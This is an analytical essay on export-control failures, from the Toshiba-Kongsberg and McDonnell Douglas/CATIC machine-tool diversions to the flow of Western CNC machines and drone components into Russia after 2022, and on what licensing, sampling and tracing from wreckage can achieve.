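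Wrubel reports that the companies split the first deal into five contracts during 1981. C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four mills, with service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg sold Tekmashimport a controller and a service agreement. Under the third contract, Kongsberg would send controllers to Toshiba Machine, which would fit them before shipment. The last two covered Wako Koeki's finder's fees. The arrangement required licences from Japan and Norway, and the companies gave both governments matching false accounts. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that the mills were two-axis machines, which CoCom allowed. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simple machines of that kind.

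The table draws on King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

| Goods | Price | What the Soviet Union received | What the exporter declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four MBP-110 mills, April 1981 | $17.4 million | Nine axes, more than 220 tonnes each, for propellers up to 9 m across | Model TDP 70/110, for a civilian power utility in Leningrad |
| NC-2000 controller and software | Uncertain | Computers to drive the mills, programs to design propellers | "Spare parts" and controls for less advanced machines |
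| Four MF-series mills, April 1983 | $10.7 million | Five axes, for giant propellers | Drilling machines |

King's College London reports Kongsberg's share of the business as $10.4 million, but someone may have confused that figure with the price of the second batch of mills, which was very close to it.

Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s, and a French company, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the order. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes an inquiry by an American law firm that Toshiba hired. According to the inquiry, Toshiba Machine's president did not want to lose out again and told the export manager to do what was necessary. When Soviet visitors came to the plant, engineers showed them only simple operations during working hours and the full range of movement after everyone had gone home. The company also spread the income from one shipment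 over two accounting periods so that the jump in sales would not stand out.

MITI's officials had several chances to notice the false declaration. Toshiba Machine's brochures did not list a TDP 70/110, as Wrubel points out, so anyone who looked up the model would have had a reason to ask questions. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times in eighteen months to install the first four mills, which was a lot of help for simple machines. Japanese newspapers alleged that a MITI official had written Toshiba Machine a memo on getting round the rules. But MITI had only ten licensing officers, and Norway had six officials overseeing its whole system, while the licensing office of the US Commerce Department had 488. A Japanese engineer who inspected one of these two-storey machines before shipment could have discovered the false declaration by counting the axes.

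### Discovery, penalties and reforms

There are two accounts of how the sale came to light. In the Japanese account, Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, threatened in December 1985 to reveal it unless someone paid him to keep quiet, and then wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials maintained that they had pieced the story together from clues, including quieter Soviet submarines. Both accounts may be true, and in both the sale was discovered outside the licensing system, which had approved everything.

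Even with a named informant, MITI's first inquiry failed because the executives all told the same false story, while employees burned records in the factory's furnaces. Newspapers published the allegations in the spring of 1987. On 30 April police searched 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes, more than a year after Kumagai's letter and six years after the first contract.

By then the courts could do little. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a three-year time limit barred Japanese prosecutors from charging anyone with selling the mills, so they charged the company with supplying parts and software afterwards. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year. Norway's two-year time limit expired on 4 June 1987, when police had charged only one of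 the eight people under investigation. Prosecutors could still add a charge of falsifying official documents against that person.

The administrative penalties hurt far more. The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year and C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The heads of Toshiba Machine and of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, resigned.

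King's College London estimates that the year-long ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million in exports, while the two sales of mills brought in $28.1 million. At equal profit margins, the illegal sales were worth the risk to a company that put the chance of discovery below about 28 percent. Toshiba Machine's executives probably thought it was much lower, since nobody had inspected anything. The executives also left out the damage to the parent company, which risked losing its American market.

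The reforms dealt mostly with staffing and punishment. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), MITI increased its licensing officers from ten to fifteen, recruited outside technical specialists and set up a council to review the most sensitive applications weekly. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. Norway proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecutions and random checks on companies' internal procedures. In March 1988, a senior US official told The Christian Science Monitor that Japan's system was much better than before.

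The Reagan administration credited diplomacy with these changes and opposed the sanctions that Congress wanted. It argued in the same position papers that mandatory punishment of foreign companies would make allies less willing to cooperate. Japan also objected, saying that policing its exporters was its own job. But Japan acted only after American pressure, and the threat of losing the American market must have made that pressure more persuasive.

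Better controls at MITI would not have stopped every sale to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that, according to Norwegian police, French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many of the machines ended up in military plants. Only West Germany answered Norway's requests for help, and officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed many of the records.

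### Whether the mills quieted Soviet submarines

American officials initially said that the mills had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. The dates make this doubtful, at least for the submarines that worried the US Navy at the time. The table combines King's College London's account with NZPA's *Soviet sub. in trouble?* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, which draws on an interview with Kumagai.

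| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Soviet yards build the first Victor III attack submarines |
| About 1980 | Soviet submarines begin to get quieter, according to the Japanese defence writer Hideo Aoki |
| April 1981 | Toshiba Machine's first contract for nine-axis mills |
| December 1983 | Technicians have installed two of the four nine-axis mills |
| Mid-1984 at the latest | Launch of the first Akula, a new and much quieter class |
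| Autumn 1984 | Technicians finish testing the nine-axis mills with their Norwegian controls, according to Kumagai |
| Late 1984 | All four five-axis mills are working |

If Kumagai's date is right, the mills were not ready until after the first Akula was launched. If the two installed by December 1983 were already cutting metal, they had only about six months to make a difference before the launch. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it "highly unlikely" that the mills had quieted the Akula or the Sierra, another new class. He pointed to other improvements that Soviet engineers had been working on for years, such as vibration-absorbing machinery mounts and quieter reactor cooling pumps.

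The mills' location is also disputed. Kumagai, who went along as an interpreter, saw two nine-axis mills at Leningrad's Baltic Shipyard, which built only surface ships. He believed that Soviet technicians watched the installation by day and repeated each step by night at the nearby United Admiralty yard, which did build submarines. King's College London places all four mills at the Baltic works but notes the later dispute. According to Wrubel, American officials came to believe that the five-axis mills were making submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones were for aircraft carriers.

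The mills may still have done harm. A navy can fit a new propeller to an old submarine in dry dock, and Soviet yards went on building Akulas for years. Polmar expected the machines to cause trouble in the long run by making good propellers faster and cheaper to produce.

Some Americans attributed the first quieting to the sale. A government source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* said that French mills had already been in the Soviet Union and the submarines had gone quiet only after the Japanese ones arrived. But officials later contradicted one another about whether the sale or the quieting came first. The historian Owen Cote counted the sale among the major blows to American submarine hunting, according to a review in the Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*. The League also reports that Rear Admiral Thomas Brooks,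 the US director of naval intelligence, said the Akula had reached noise levels American planners had not expected before the early 1990s. That surprise could equally reflect a sudden gain from imported mills or years of Soviet progress that American analysts had underestimated. The mills probably helped with later propellers but did not start the improvement.

The claims about the size of the change need care too. King's College London reports an allegation that the sale made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and Wrubel cites Senator Jesse Helms's claim that the distance at which NATO could hear one had fallen from 200 miles to 10. If a submarine radiates sound with power $P$, the range at which a listener can hear it grows as $\sqrt{P}$ when the sound spreads in every direction, and as $P$ when layers in the sea trap the sound so that it spreads only sideways. A twentyfold cut in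 power therefore reduces 200 miles to about 45 in the first case and to 10 in the second. Helms's figure fits the second case, in which making a submarine quieter shortens the range more.

Estimates of the damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | The Pentagon's minimum for undoing the damage |
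| More than $10 billion | Modifying American equipment to detect quieter submarines |
| $25 billion to $30 billion | Extra spending on anti-submarine warfare over 15 to 20 years |
| $30 billion | Thirty more US submarines at $1 billion each |
| Up to $100 billion | The top of the range that King's College London reports, with no breakdown |

The figure of $25 billion to $30 billion came from a secret assessment by US military intelligence, which an unnamed Pentagon source described to The Christian Science Monitor. The assessment put the Soviet gain at seven to ten years of propeller development. The $30 billion figure for submarines came from a congressman's remark to Japan's trade minister, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

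All the larger figures attribute the whole cost of countering quieter submarines to one sale. If Soviet yards would have reached the same standard anyway, the sale only made the United States spend the money sooner. For example, spending $27.5 billion three years early, at 5 percent annual interest, costs about $3.7 billion. That is a large loss from a $28 million sale, but only about a seventh of the $27.5 billion.

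### Machine tools for a factory that did not exist

The second case began when McDonnell Douglas decided to close a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber, the C-17 transport aircraft and the Peacekeeper missile. The company had agreed in 1992 to build 40 airliners in China with the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), the main purchasing arm of the Chinese military and a buyer for much of the country's civil aviation. CATIC wanted the plant's machine tools, which were worth about $5 million. In September 1993 it wrote to McDonnell Douglas that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the airliner programme, which was worth about $1 billion.

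GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) follows the licences month by month. In May 1994 the company applied to export 32 machines, 19 of which needed individual licences, including ten five-axis machines. It said the machines would go to a new CATIC Machining Center in Beijing, but construction would not start until that October, so officials had no premises to check.

Defense Department officials had other doubts. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the machines could make far more parts than 40 airliners required. In July the press reported that China would build only 20 of the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas assured the department in August that it had a binding contract for 40, although it had agreed in principle in May to change the contract. The company also pressed for a quick decision, saying that the Air Force was forcing it out of the Ohio plant and that storage was costing $45,000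 a month. GAO learned that the company had chosen the departure date itself and that the Air Force began charging about $7,500 a month in September.

The Commerce Department answered that the machines were 9 to 26 years old, that foreign companies sold similar or better ones, and that American staff would be on site for at least four years. The Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first objected strongly or recommended refusal. They gave way once the departments agreed on conditions, partly because some defence officials expected the committee to approve the sale anyway.

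In a cable on 13 September 1994, the US embassy in Beijing reported that a senior CATIC official had given the written assurance the licences required. The embassy also warned that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre and might put it in another city. The Commerce Department issued the licences the next day. Defense Department officials told GAO that they never received the cable.

McDonnell Douglas shipped most of the machines between November 1994 and February 1995. When its staff looked for them on 24 March, six were at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made motorcycles as well as fighter aircraft and cruise missiles for the Chinese military. These six were a five-axis machine, three three-axis machines, a measuring machine and a hydraulic stretch press, which shapes sheet metal over a form. The rest were in two places in the port of Tianjin.

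The company reported this in writing on 4 April. Commerce Department licensing staff took six weeks to suspend the four licences for machines that had not yet left the United States. The department's Office of Export Enforcement took no formal action until 7 November, when it opened an investigation after a written request from the Defense Department. GAO put this delay at six months, but the dates in its chronology make it seven. A senior official explained the delay by saying that licensing staff could correct the problem by changing the licences. The Los Angeles field office asked for an order cutting CATIC off from American exports, but headquarters refused because the law reserved such orders for preventing imminent violations.

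TAL Industries, a CATIC subsidiary in California, certified in April 1994 that the stretch press would be held in a Beijing warehouse. It was not punished until 2001, when it pleaded no contest to making a false statement and paid a $1 million fine and a $1.32 million civil penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001). It also lost its export privileges for ten years.

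McDonnell Douglas's responsibility was harder to establish. According to the Taipei Times (1999), the 1999 indictment alleged that Nanchang officials had inspected the equipment beforehand and that the company had not told licensing officers about CATIC's first inquiry, which concerned military use. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The company, by then part of Boeing, paid a civil fine of $2.12 million, the legal maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001). Boeing (2001) presented the settlement as confirmation that it had done nothing wrong, though the fine settled allegations of false statements and broken licence conditions.

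### What the fourteen conditions achieved

The licences came with 14 conditions. The buyer had to keep the machines in one place until the factory was ready and use them only for McDonnell Douglas airliner work. Passwords would restrict each controller to approved programs, and a meter would record its running hours. McDonnell Douglas had to report where the machines were and, for two years after installation, inspect them every quarter.

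The condition on storage let McDonnell Douglas check compliance before anyone used the machines. Its staff found the diversion 34 days after the last shipment. Nanchang had put up a building for the stretch press, but the press was not working and the building had no electricity. The other five machines were still in their crates. The Commerce Department refused a request to leave the machines at Nanchang for making trainer aircraft and motorcycles, and approved a move to the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners. Five arrived by the end of January 1996, and the last pieces of the press arrived that August. GAO concluded that nobody had misused any of them. The four large machines still in New York never reached CATIC under those licences.

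The passwords and meters did not help with this, because they applied only after installation. One reviewer had pointed out during the debate that a meter shows how long a machine has run but not what it has made. Another doubted that visiting staff could tell whether an unfamiliar part was military or civilian.

Several other things made the recovery possible. The machines were too big to hide and took months to install. CATIC still wanted four more of them, as well as an airliner programme that depended on American goodwill. McDonnell Douglas had people in China who could check on the machines. This mattered because the Chinese government objected to American inspections, and no US official visited Nanchang to see the machines. But the US government was then relying on a company that wanted to please the buyer and later applied to leave the machines where they were. When an embassy official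 finally saw the equipment in Shanghai in April 1996, it was in more than 100 crates, too many to open. The Shanghai factory already had two stretch presses and no plans for a third.

### Thirty-one machines and eighteen million motors

The 217 applications for five-axis mills and grinders from 2001 to 2007 averaged 31 a year. With so few, officials can spend a summer debating a single sale, as they did with CATIC. By contrast, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. At four motors each, those drones would need about 18 million motors, not counting motors for Russian or civilian drones.

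If each application covered 1,000 motors, officials would receive 18,000 applications a year, about 580 times as many as for the machines. With $M$ motors a year and $q$ motors on each licence, there are $M/q$ applications, so larger lots would reduce the number but release more motors with each undetected false declaration. Lots of 100,000 would reduce the total to a manageable 180 applications, but one undetected false declaration would then release enough motors for 25,000 drones.

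Reviewing each sale would also be slow. If a review took 70 days, as reviews of five-axis machines did on average, a drone designer might have switched to a different motor by the time the licence arrived.

Sampling is a cheaper way to check. If a buyer has diverted a fraction $f$ of a delivery, an inspector who looks for $n$ items chosen at random will find at least one missing with probability

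$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

An inspector needs to look for 59 randomly chosen items to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that 5 percent are missing, whether the buyer received a thousand or a million. But this works only if an honest buyer would still have the items. McDonnell Douglas's staff knew that a missing press was a violation, but a motor may be missing because its drone crashed or a dealer sold it, and most dealers keep no record of where each motor went.

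Inspectors could instead compare the number of motors a drone factory buys with the number of drones it sells. A factory that bought 40,000 motors and sold 6,000 four-motor drones has used 24,000, and should be able to show most of the other 16,000 in its stores. Accountants can do this without seeing the drones. The check would catch a factory that was a front for another buyer, but it would be little use against shops that sell loose motors, where many small builders buy theirs.

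Piston engines for long-range drones are far easier to license than FPV motors. One Russian factory built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in eight months of 2024. At that rate it needed about 7,000 engines a year, one per drone. If they were shipped in consignments of 100, officials would have 70 applications to review, a little more than twice the number for five-axis machines. Ten times the output would mean 700 applications. An official can also check whether a buyer's paragliding business is large enough to need thousands of 37 kW engines. The case-by-case scrutiny that exposed the weak points in the CATIC sale is therefore feasible for these engines but impossible for FPV motors.

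### Locks, meters and cheap parts

Machine-tool makers have tried to build some of the checking into the product. Watts and colleagues report that Mori Seiki, Yamazaki Mazak, Okuma and other Japanese companies fitted devices that stop a machine working if someone moves it. Typically a sensor detects the movement, and the controller will not run again until the maker has confirmed the new location and unlocked it. Many controllers also connect to the internet for maintenance, which can let the maker see what the machine has been cutting but can also expose a defence factory's designs to outsiders.

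A movement lock would not have stopped Toshiba Machine, whose own technicians installed the mills where the buyer wanted them. It would have helped at Nanchang only if the machines had also needed the maker's approval to start for the first time. A buyer may also be able to remove the lock. GAO's experts confirmed that old machine tools are easy to upgrade with new electronics and software, and companies in China offered that service. Replacing the controller removes any lock inside it, though the machine then needs recalibration to recover its accuracy.

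A lock triggered by movement would be useless on a drone part, so it would have to check something else, such as the part's position or a code from the maker.

| Part | Could it hold a lock? | The buyer's way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Five-axis machine | Yes, in the controller | Fit another controller |
| Small electric motor | No, it is copper, steel and magnets | None needed |
| Piston engine | Only in an electronic ignition unit | Fit a different ignition unit |
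| Speed controller, autopilot | Yes, in the processor | Load open-source software, or buy an unlocked board |
| Onboard AI computer | Yes, in the processor | Buy from a maker that fits no lock |

The hardware needed to lock electronic parts is inexpensive. A chip that stores a secret key securely costs about a dollar, and even a $50 computer can carry one. But the maker would also have to verify each buyer before issuing the code, and that could cost more than the part. The Ukrainian maker of the locked TFL-1 guidance module sells to customers it knows and wants to protect. A company selling to the public has an incentive to leave the lock out, because it makes the company's board more trouble to use than a competitor's.

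A lock based on position that disables a board near the front stops the defender's drones along with the attacker's, because both armies fly over the same ground. The lock also depends on the board's satellite receiver, which the owner can disconnect or feed with false signals.

The passwords in the CATIC licences suggest another approach, an onboard computer that runs only programs its maker has approved. The maker would then have to judge every customer's software, even though boards like Nvidia's Jetson are meant to let engineers run whatever they write. This approach would also have the problem that reviewers raised about the meters, because a network that draws boxes around trucks can count traffic or pick targets, and the maker cannot tell from the program which use the customer intends. The licence application may also be truthful when it is made, since a company can buy a thousand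 boards intending to use them in farm robots and load different software a year later.

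## Finding goods diverted through third countries

Goods can be diverted even when the licence application was truthful, so export controls also depend on investigators who look for goods after they have left. The largest recent test of their work has been Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition of 39 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, restricted exports to it of machine tools and of electronics used in weapons. Russian factories kept obtaining both, mostly through countries outside the coalition.

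### Counting the machines

The best-known count comes from the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation. It used customs data to estimate that Russia imported $18.2 billion of CNC machines and related goods from January 2023 to July 2024. The table combines the breakdowns in Moiseienko's *The Billion-Dollar Supply Chain Behind Russia’s Weapons-Making Machines* and Litnarovych's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions*.

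| Goods | Value | Where manufacturers made them |
|---|---|---|
| CNC machines | About $4.2 billion | China 62 percent, Taiwan 9 percent, South Korea 5 percent |
| Components | More than $12.8 billion | China almost half, Switzerland over a fifth |
| Consumables | Nearly $1.2 billion | European countries about 16 percent |

The Council's headline figure is more than 22,000 machines, but *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines* (Kryzhnyi, 2025) applies it to machines, components and consumables together. The figure is more likely to cover machines only. European machines alone account for more than 10,000 items, so the remaining 12,000 would have to include $14 billion worth of parts, at over a million dollars each.

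The 22,000 machines varied widely, and not all were the kind that make missile parts. The roughly 10,000 European ones were worth about $403 million, or about $40,000 each, while a new five-axis machine usually costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most of them must have been small, simple or old. The other 12,000 cost an average of about $314,000.

The figure for components needs even more caution than the $4.2 billion for complete machines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Machine Tools Serve as Russia’s Safety Net* cites United Nations statistics that put Russia's imports of machine-tool parts at $76 million for the first eleven months of 2023. That covers only three customs codes, for goods such as tool holders and clamps. Even so, the Council's monthly average is nearly a hundred times higher, so its definition must include many goods, perhaps bearings and motors, that are also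 used in other machinery.

According to Kyiv Post, the Council's chief analyst, Olena Yurchenko, said that at least 190 of the 210 Russian importers it examined had worked with defence companies. Some of the machines may have gone to civilian factories, because the same dealers sell to them too.

### Why China's share is 62 percent in one study and 90 in another

The Council has published conflicting estimates of China's share of Russia's machine-tool imports. *Third-best option* (Yurchenko, Hutyk and colleagues, August 2024) put it at 80 to 90 percent, and a Council study five months later put it at 62 percent.

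The figures most likely differ because the 62 percent covers machines made in China, while the higher figure covers machines supplied from China. Yurchenko and colleagues include coalition countries' machines that Chinese companies re-exported. If every Taiwanese and South Korean machine in the later study had also come through China, China's share would be about 76 percent, and adding some Japanese and European machines would raise it above 80 percent. Some of these machines did not come through China, so the difference in coverage can explain only part of the gap.

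The rest may come from gaps in the statistics. Jamestown Foundation puts China's share of Russia's machine-tool imports at 28 percent in 2021, nearly 60 percent in 2022 and about 90 percent in 2023. But Russia stopped publishing complete import figures in March 2022, so analysts have to add up what other countries say they sold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese exporters traded openly with Russia, even in controlled goods, while few other countries were willing to report trade that got round Western restrictions. If China reports all its sales $C$ and other countries report only a fraction $r$ of theirs, $O$, the share that analysts measure is

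$$\frac{C}{C + rO}.$$

A country with a true share of 62 percent would have a measured share of 90 percent if the other countries reported only 18 percent of their sales. Similar underreporting would explain why Jamestown found that China supplied 80 to 90 percent of machine-tool parts in 2023, while the Council put China's share of components at about half.

The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) puts China's share of foreign machine tools, by number instead of value, at 20 percent before the invasion, 62 percent at the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024. The match with the Council's 62 percent is a coincidence, because the two figures cover different periods and measure different things.

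The lower number is more useful for someone writing export rules because it implies that more than a third of the machines, by value, came from manufacturers elsewhere, many in countries that forbid the trade.

### How the machines got there

When a foreign company leaves Russia, it may leave behind a subsidiary that still has customers. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, followed several such subsidiaries in *War Machine* (2024). Gühring, a German maker of cutting tools, announced in May 2022 that it would close its Russian branch. The branch, a company in Moscow, kept trading and had received at least 979 shipments of Gühring products from a group of Turkish firms by July 2023. Gühring said that the Russian government would not let it sell its stake and that it no longer had any influence over the company.

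Machines also reach Russia through European manufacturers' subsidiaries in other countries, which the EU's rules have not fully bound. Litnarovych reports that the Council traced at least 57 machines, worth $26.5 million, to subsidiaries in countries such as Turkey and China. These were a tiny share of the 22,000 machines counted, but they cost about $465,000 each on average, more than eleven times the average for the European machines. Seventeen came from the Istanbul branch of the German company Emag, and some reportedly went to a plant that makes launchers for ballistic missiles.

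Brokers in third countries handle much of the remaining trade. For *Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026), reporters posed as suppliers to the Russian army and asked a Turkish dealer for a lathe made in Pleszew, Poland, by the German-Japanese group DMG Mori. The dealer sent a catalogue of Western machines. Customs data showed at least 48 earlier shipments from Turkey to Russia of machines from the Pleszew factory. Since 2022, the Polish government had approved nearly 4,000 exports of controlled CNC machines, almost 600 of them for end users in Turkey. DMG Mori denied any part in illegal exports but said it could not rule out resale by others.

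The dealer also told the reporters that new machines had become riskier and harder to import, and offered them a lightly used one. C4ADS had noticed the same shift to used machines two years earlier and took it as a sign that Russian suppliers were struggling to get new equipment. Used machines are harder to control because the maker sold them years ago, often to an honest factory, and has no say in the resale. An auction house or second-hand dealer may never have dealt with an export office.

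Some machines come from countries whose officials do not seem to know what their own companies make. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty traced about €27.5 million worth of grinding and other machines from the Serbian manufacturer Grindex that entered Russia between March 2022 and March 2025. Some reached companies that make aircraft parts, and one went to a design bureau that helps develop the Iskander-M missile, according to The Insider's *Serbian manufacturer Grindex supplied Russia with with €27.5 million in machine tools* (2026). Serbia's trade ministry said it had issued Grindex no licences for dual-use exports but could not say whether the machines needed any.

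### Japanese and German controllers in Chinese machines

A machine made in China may still depend on parts from the coalition. The controller is among the hardest parts to make, and many Chinese manufacturers buy theirs from Fanuc of Japan or Siemens of Germany, usually legally. Once a Chinese factory builds the controller into a machine, the machine counts as Chinese and can be sent on to Russia, because China has never joined the sanctions.

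Russian customers often ask for these controllers. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, reported in March 2025 that Russian engineers had experience with Western systems and had written most of their programs for those systems. One factory manager, in a promotional interview quoted in ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders*, said the company chose Fanuc because it was easier to find and train staff. The machines in these promotional interviews carried brand names that appear only on Russian websites. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, compared the models with manufacturers' catalogues and matched them to two Chinese makers and one Taiwanese maker.

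The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) summarises documents that the German newspaper Die Zeit published in September 2026. Priminer has a German company but builds its machines in China, many of them with Siemens controllers. Customers of its Russian office included a drone maker in Kazan that was already under American and EU sanctions when it received two machines in June 2023. The United States sanctioned the Russian office in February 2024, but by April its dealer was planning to continue deliveries under another label. Priminer's German company said it had broken no rules and had no legal connection to the Russian one.

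Siemens had end-user declarations from its Chinese partner and contractual guarantees against deliveries to Russia, but it admitted that individual goods could reach Russia without its knowledge and opened an internal review. Fanuc also requires customers to promise in writing not to supply Russia. The Chinese buyer CATIC gave the same kind of written assurances about the McDonnell Douglas machines, but in the Siemens and Fanuc cases nobody from the manufacturer visits the factory where the machine ends up.

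UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve*, published in November 2026, describes a machine with a Fanuc control panel at that year's Moscow trade fair. Its Chinese maker, Ningbo Blin Machinery, had been under EU sanctions since 2024. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government set up, could not establish when Fanuc had made the controller or how Ningbo Blin obtained it. Ningbo Blin may have bought it before the sanctions, so the machine does not prove that the ban on sales to the company failed.

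This dependence gives Japan and Germany some influence over exports from China. Their governments could refuse controllers to Chinese companies that sell to Russian arms plants, without having to stop every finished machine. They would need to act against the maker as well as the Russian office, which the United States did not do with Priminer. Refusing controllers would also give Chinese factories another reason to develop their own.

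### What autumn 2026 added about the missile plants

On 26 October 2026 HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, published details of 30 foreign machines and instruments at companies that make Russian ballistic missiles and their parts. They came from China, Germany, Taiwan, the United States, Turkey, Switzerland and Italy (h.ua, *ГУР оприлюднило дані про 30 одиниць іноземного обладнання на російських заводах ракет*, 2026). Manufacturers outside China made 17 of them (Vivdych, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries*, 2026).

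The list includes a Chinese five-axis machining centre at the Votkinsk plant, which makes the Iskander-M missile. Votkinsk had been under sanctions for years, and HUR had already reported that it bought Chinese and Taiwanese machines after the invasion, according to Kyiv Post's *Japan, China, Taiwan Tech Is Keeping Russia’s Missile Production Alive*. Kyiv Independent found that the plant has also hired thousands of workers and put up new buildings despite the restrictions.

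HUR's advice was mostly about what happens after delivery. It called for visits to the sites where machines operate, audits of distributors, and control over spare parts, software updates, technical fluids and repairs. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) helps explain why. By October 2025 HUR had identified nearly 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 Russian arms plants, and StateWatch estimated that over 80 percent had arrived before the full-scale invasion. Export controls that began in 2022 came too late to stop those deliveries, but restrictions on service could still affect the machines.

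Morozova and colleagues say that more than 1,400 machines have reached 170 factories in breach of sanctions since February 2022, but StateWatch's differing account is better supported. StateWatch's analysts relied on the dates of factory videos, leasing contracts and procurement documents, and another group found a similar pattern in Russian import records from 2017 to 2021.

HUR has argued that machines fail quickly without maintenance, updates and parts, referring to an armoured-vehicle plant with more than 260 Western machines, all bought before 2022, according to Kyiv Post. But the plant was still relying on them years later, so either the machines lasted longer than HUR expected or the parts got through. The components in the Council's data suggest the second explanation is at least largely right. However, the arms maker Kalashnikov reported trouble with servicing in 2022, according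 to StateWatch.

### Tracing a part from the wreckage

Investigators who study drones and missiles usually start with a damaged circuit board. Conflict Armament Research, which photographs weapons where they fall, sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons between February 2022 and April 2025. Hayes found that companies and governments often answered that the part was not under export controls when it was sold. One European maker of a relay found in a North Korean missile said it could add little more because it mass-produced the relays without serial numbers, sold them through several distributors, and could not see later sales, some of them online.

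A batch code can still narrow the search. Suppose a manufacturer's distributors have 2,000 customers and each batch goes to 100 of them, chosen at random. One code leaves 100 suspects. If investigators trace parts from $k$ batches that all passed through the same diverter, the expected number of innocent customers who also bought from every batch is about

$$2000 \times 0.05^k.$$

That is 5 after two batches and 0.25 after three, so a few traces could in principle identify the diverter. Conflict Armament Research similarly overlays the answers from different manufacturers, and it found that hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors.

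The calculation overstates how well the method works, because real customers do not buy at random. A large wholesaler buys from nearly every batch, so it will appear in nearly every result even if it is careful. Investigators who repeatedly find the same distributor know where to ask next, but not whether the distributor did anything wrong.

Diverted parts can also be years old when investigators find them. A European company made two components, one in 2017 and one in 2021, and legally sold both to a distributor in Hong Kong. In 2024, investigators recovered them in Ukraine from a North Korean missile and traced them to wholesalers in China, but no further. One wholesaler had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009, which a distributor could have discovered before the sale. Shahed parts can be much newer, like the three-month-old power converter.

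In a sample of 3,211 components, Russian companies made about 36 percent of those from Russian missiles and 7 percent of those from Russian drones. Investigators also dated 466 parts in one Kh-69 cruise missile built between April and June 2024. Russian companies had made 29 percent of the parts dated 2021, 90 percent of those dated 2023 and 94 percent of those dated 2024. One missile is not enough evidence to choose between two explanations. Russian chips may have been replacing foreign ones, or foreign parts may now take a year or more to arrive, in which case a new missile would contain older foreign parts and recent Russian ones even if the overall mix had hardly changed.

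The V2U, a drone that can select its own targets, shows how heavily a drone maker can rely on one country. It uses Chinese minicomputers, satellite-navigation modules, motors, batteries and data storage, according to Ukrainian military intelligence documents cited in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026). Most of these parts are ordinary commercial goods, and Chinese law did not forbid their sale to Russia.

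Component counts from wreckage need checking as much as customs totals do. According to the President of Ukraine, sanctions commissioner Vladyslav Vlasiuk said that weapons fired at Kyiv and its region over six months contained 35,000 foreign components. He counted about 5,700 drones and 660 missiles, or between five and six components per weapon, but investigators found roughly 100 electronic components in each Shahed-type drone they sampled. Vlasiuk's figure may cover only the restricted or most important parts, and the true total was probably many times higher.

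### The Common High Priority List

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan use the evidence from wreckage to maintain the Common High Priority List. The February 2024 version has 50 customs codes in four tiers.

| Tier | Goods | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Critical to guided weapons, and Russia makes too few |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as parts for wireless communication | Russia may make some but prefers the coalition's |
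| 3.A | Further electronic components | Found in weapons, but more countries make them |
| 3.B | Mechanical and other components | Found in weapons |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed to produce circuit boards and modules |
| 4.B | CNC machine tools and their components | Russia's arms makers rely heavily on the coalition's |

Each government bans exports of these goods to Russia under its own law. Exporters, banks and customs officers use the common list to decide which shipments to other countries to check more closely. An electronics dealer that receives a large order for Tier 1 chips from a new company in a country that used to buy few of them should ask who the final user is. EU exporters of certain goods must also put a "no Russia" clause in their contracts, which forbids the buyer to re-export the goods to Russia.

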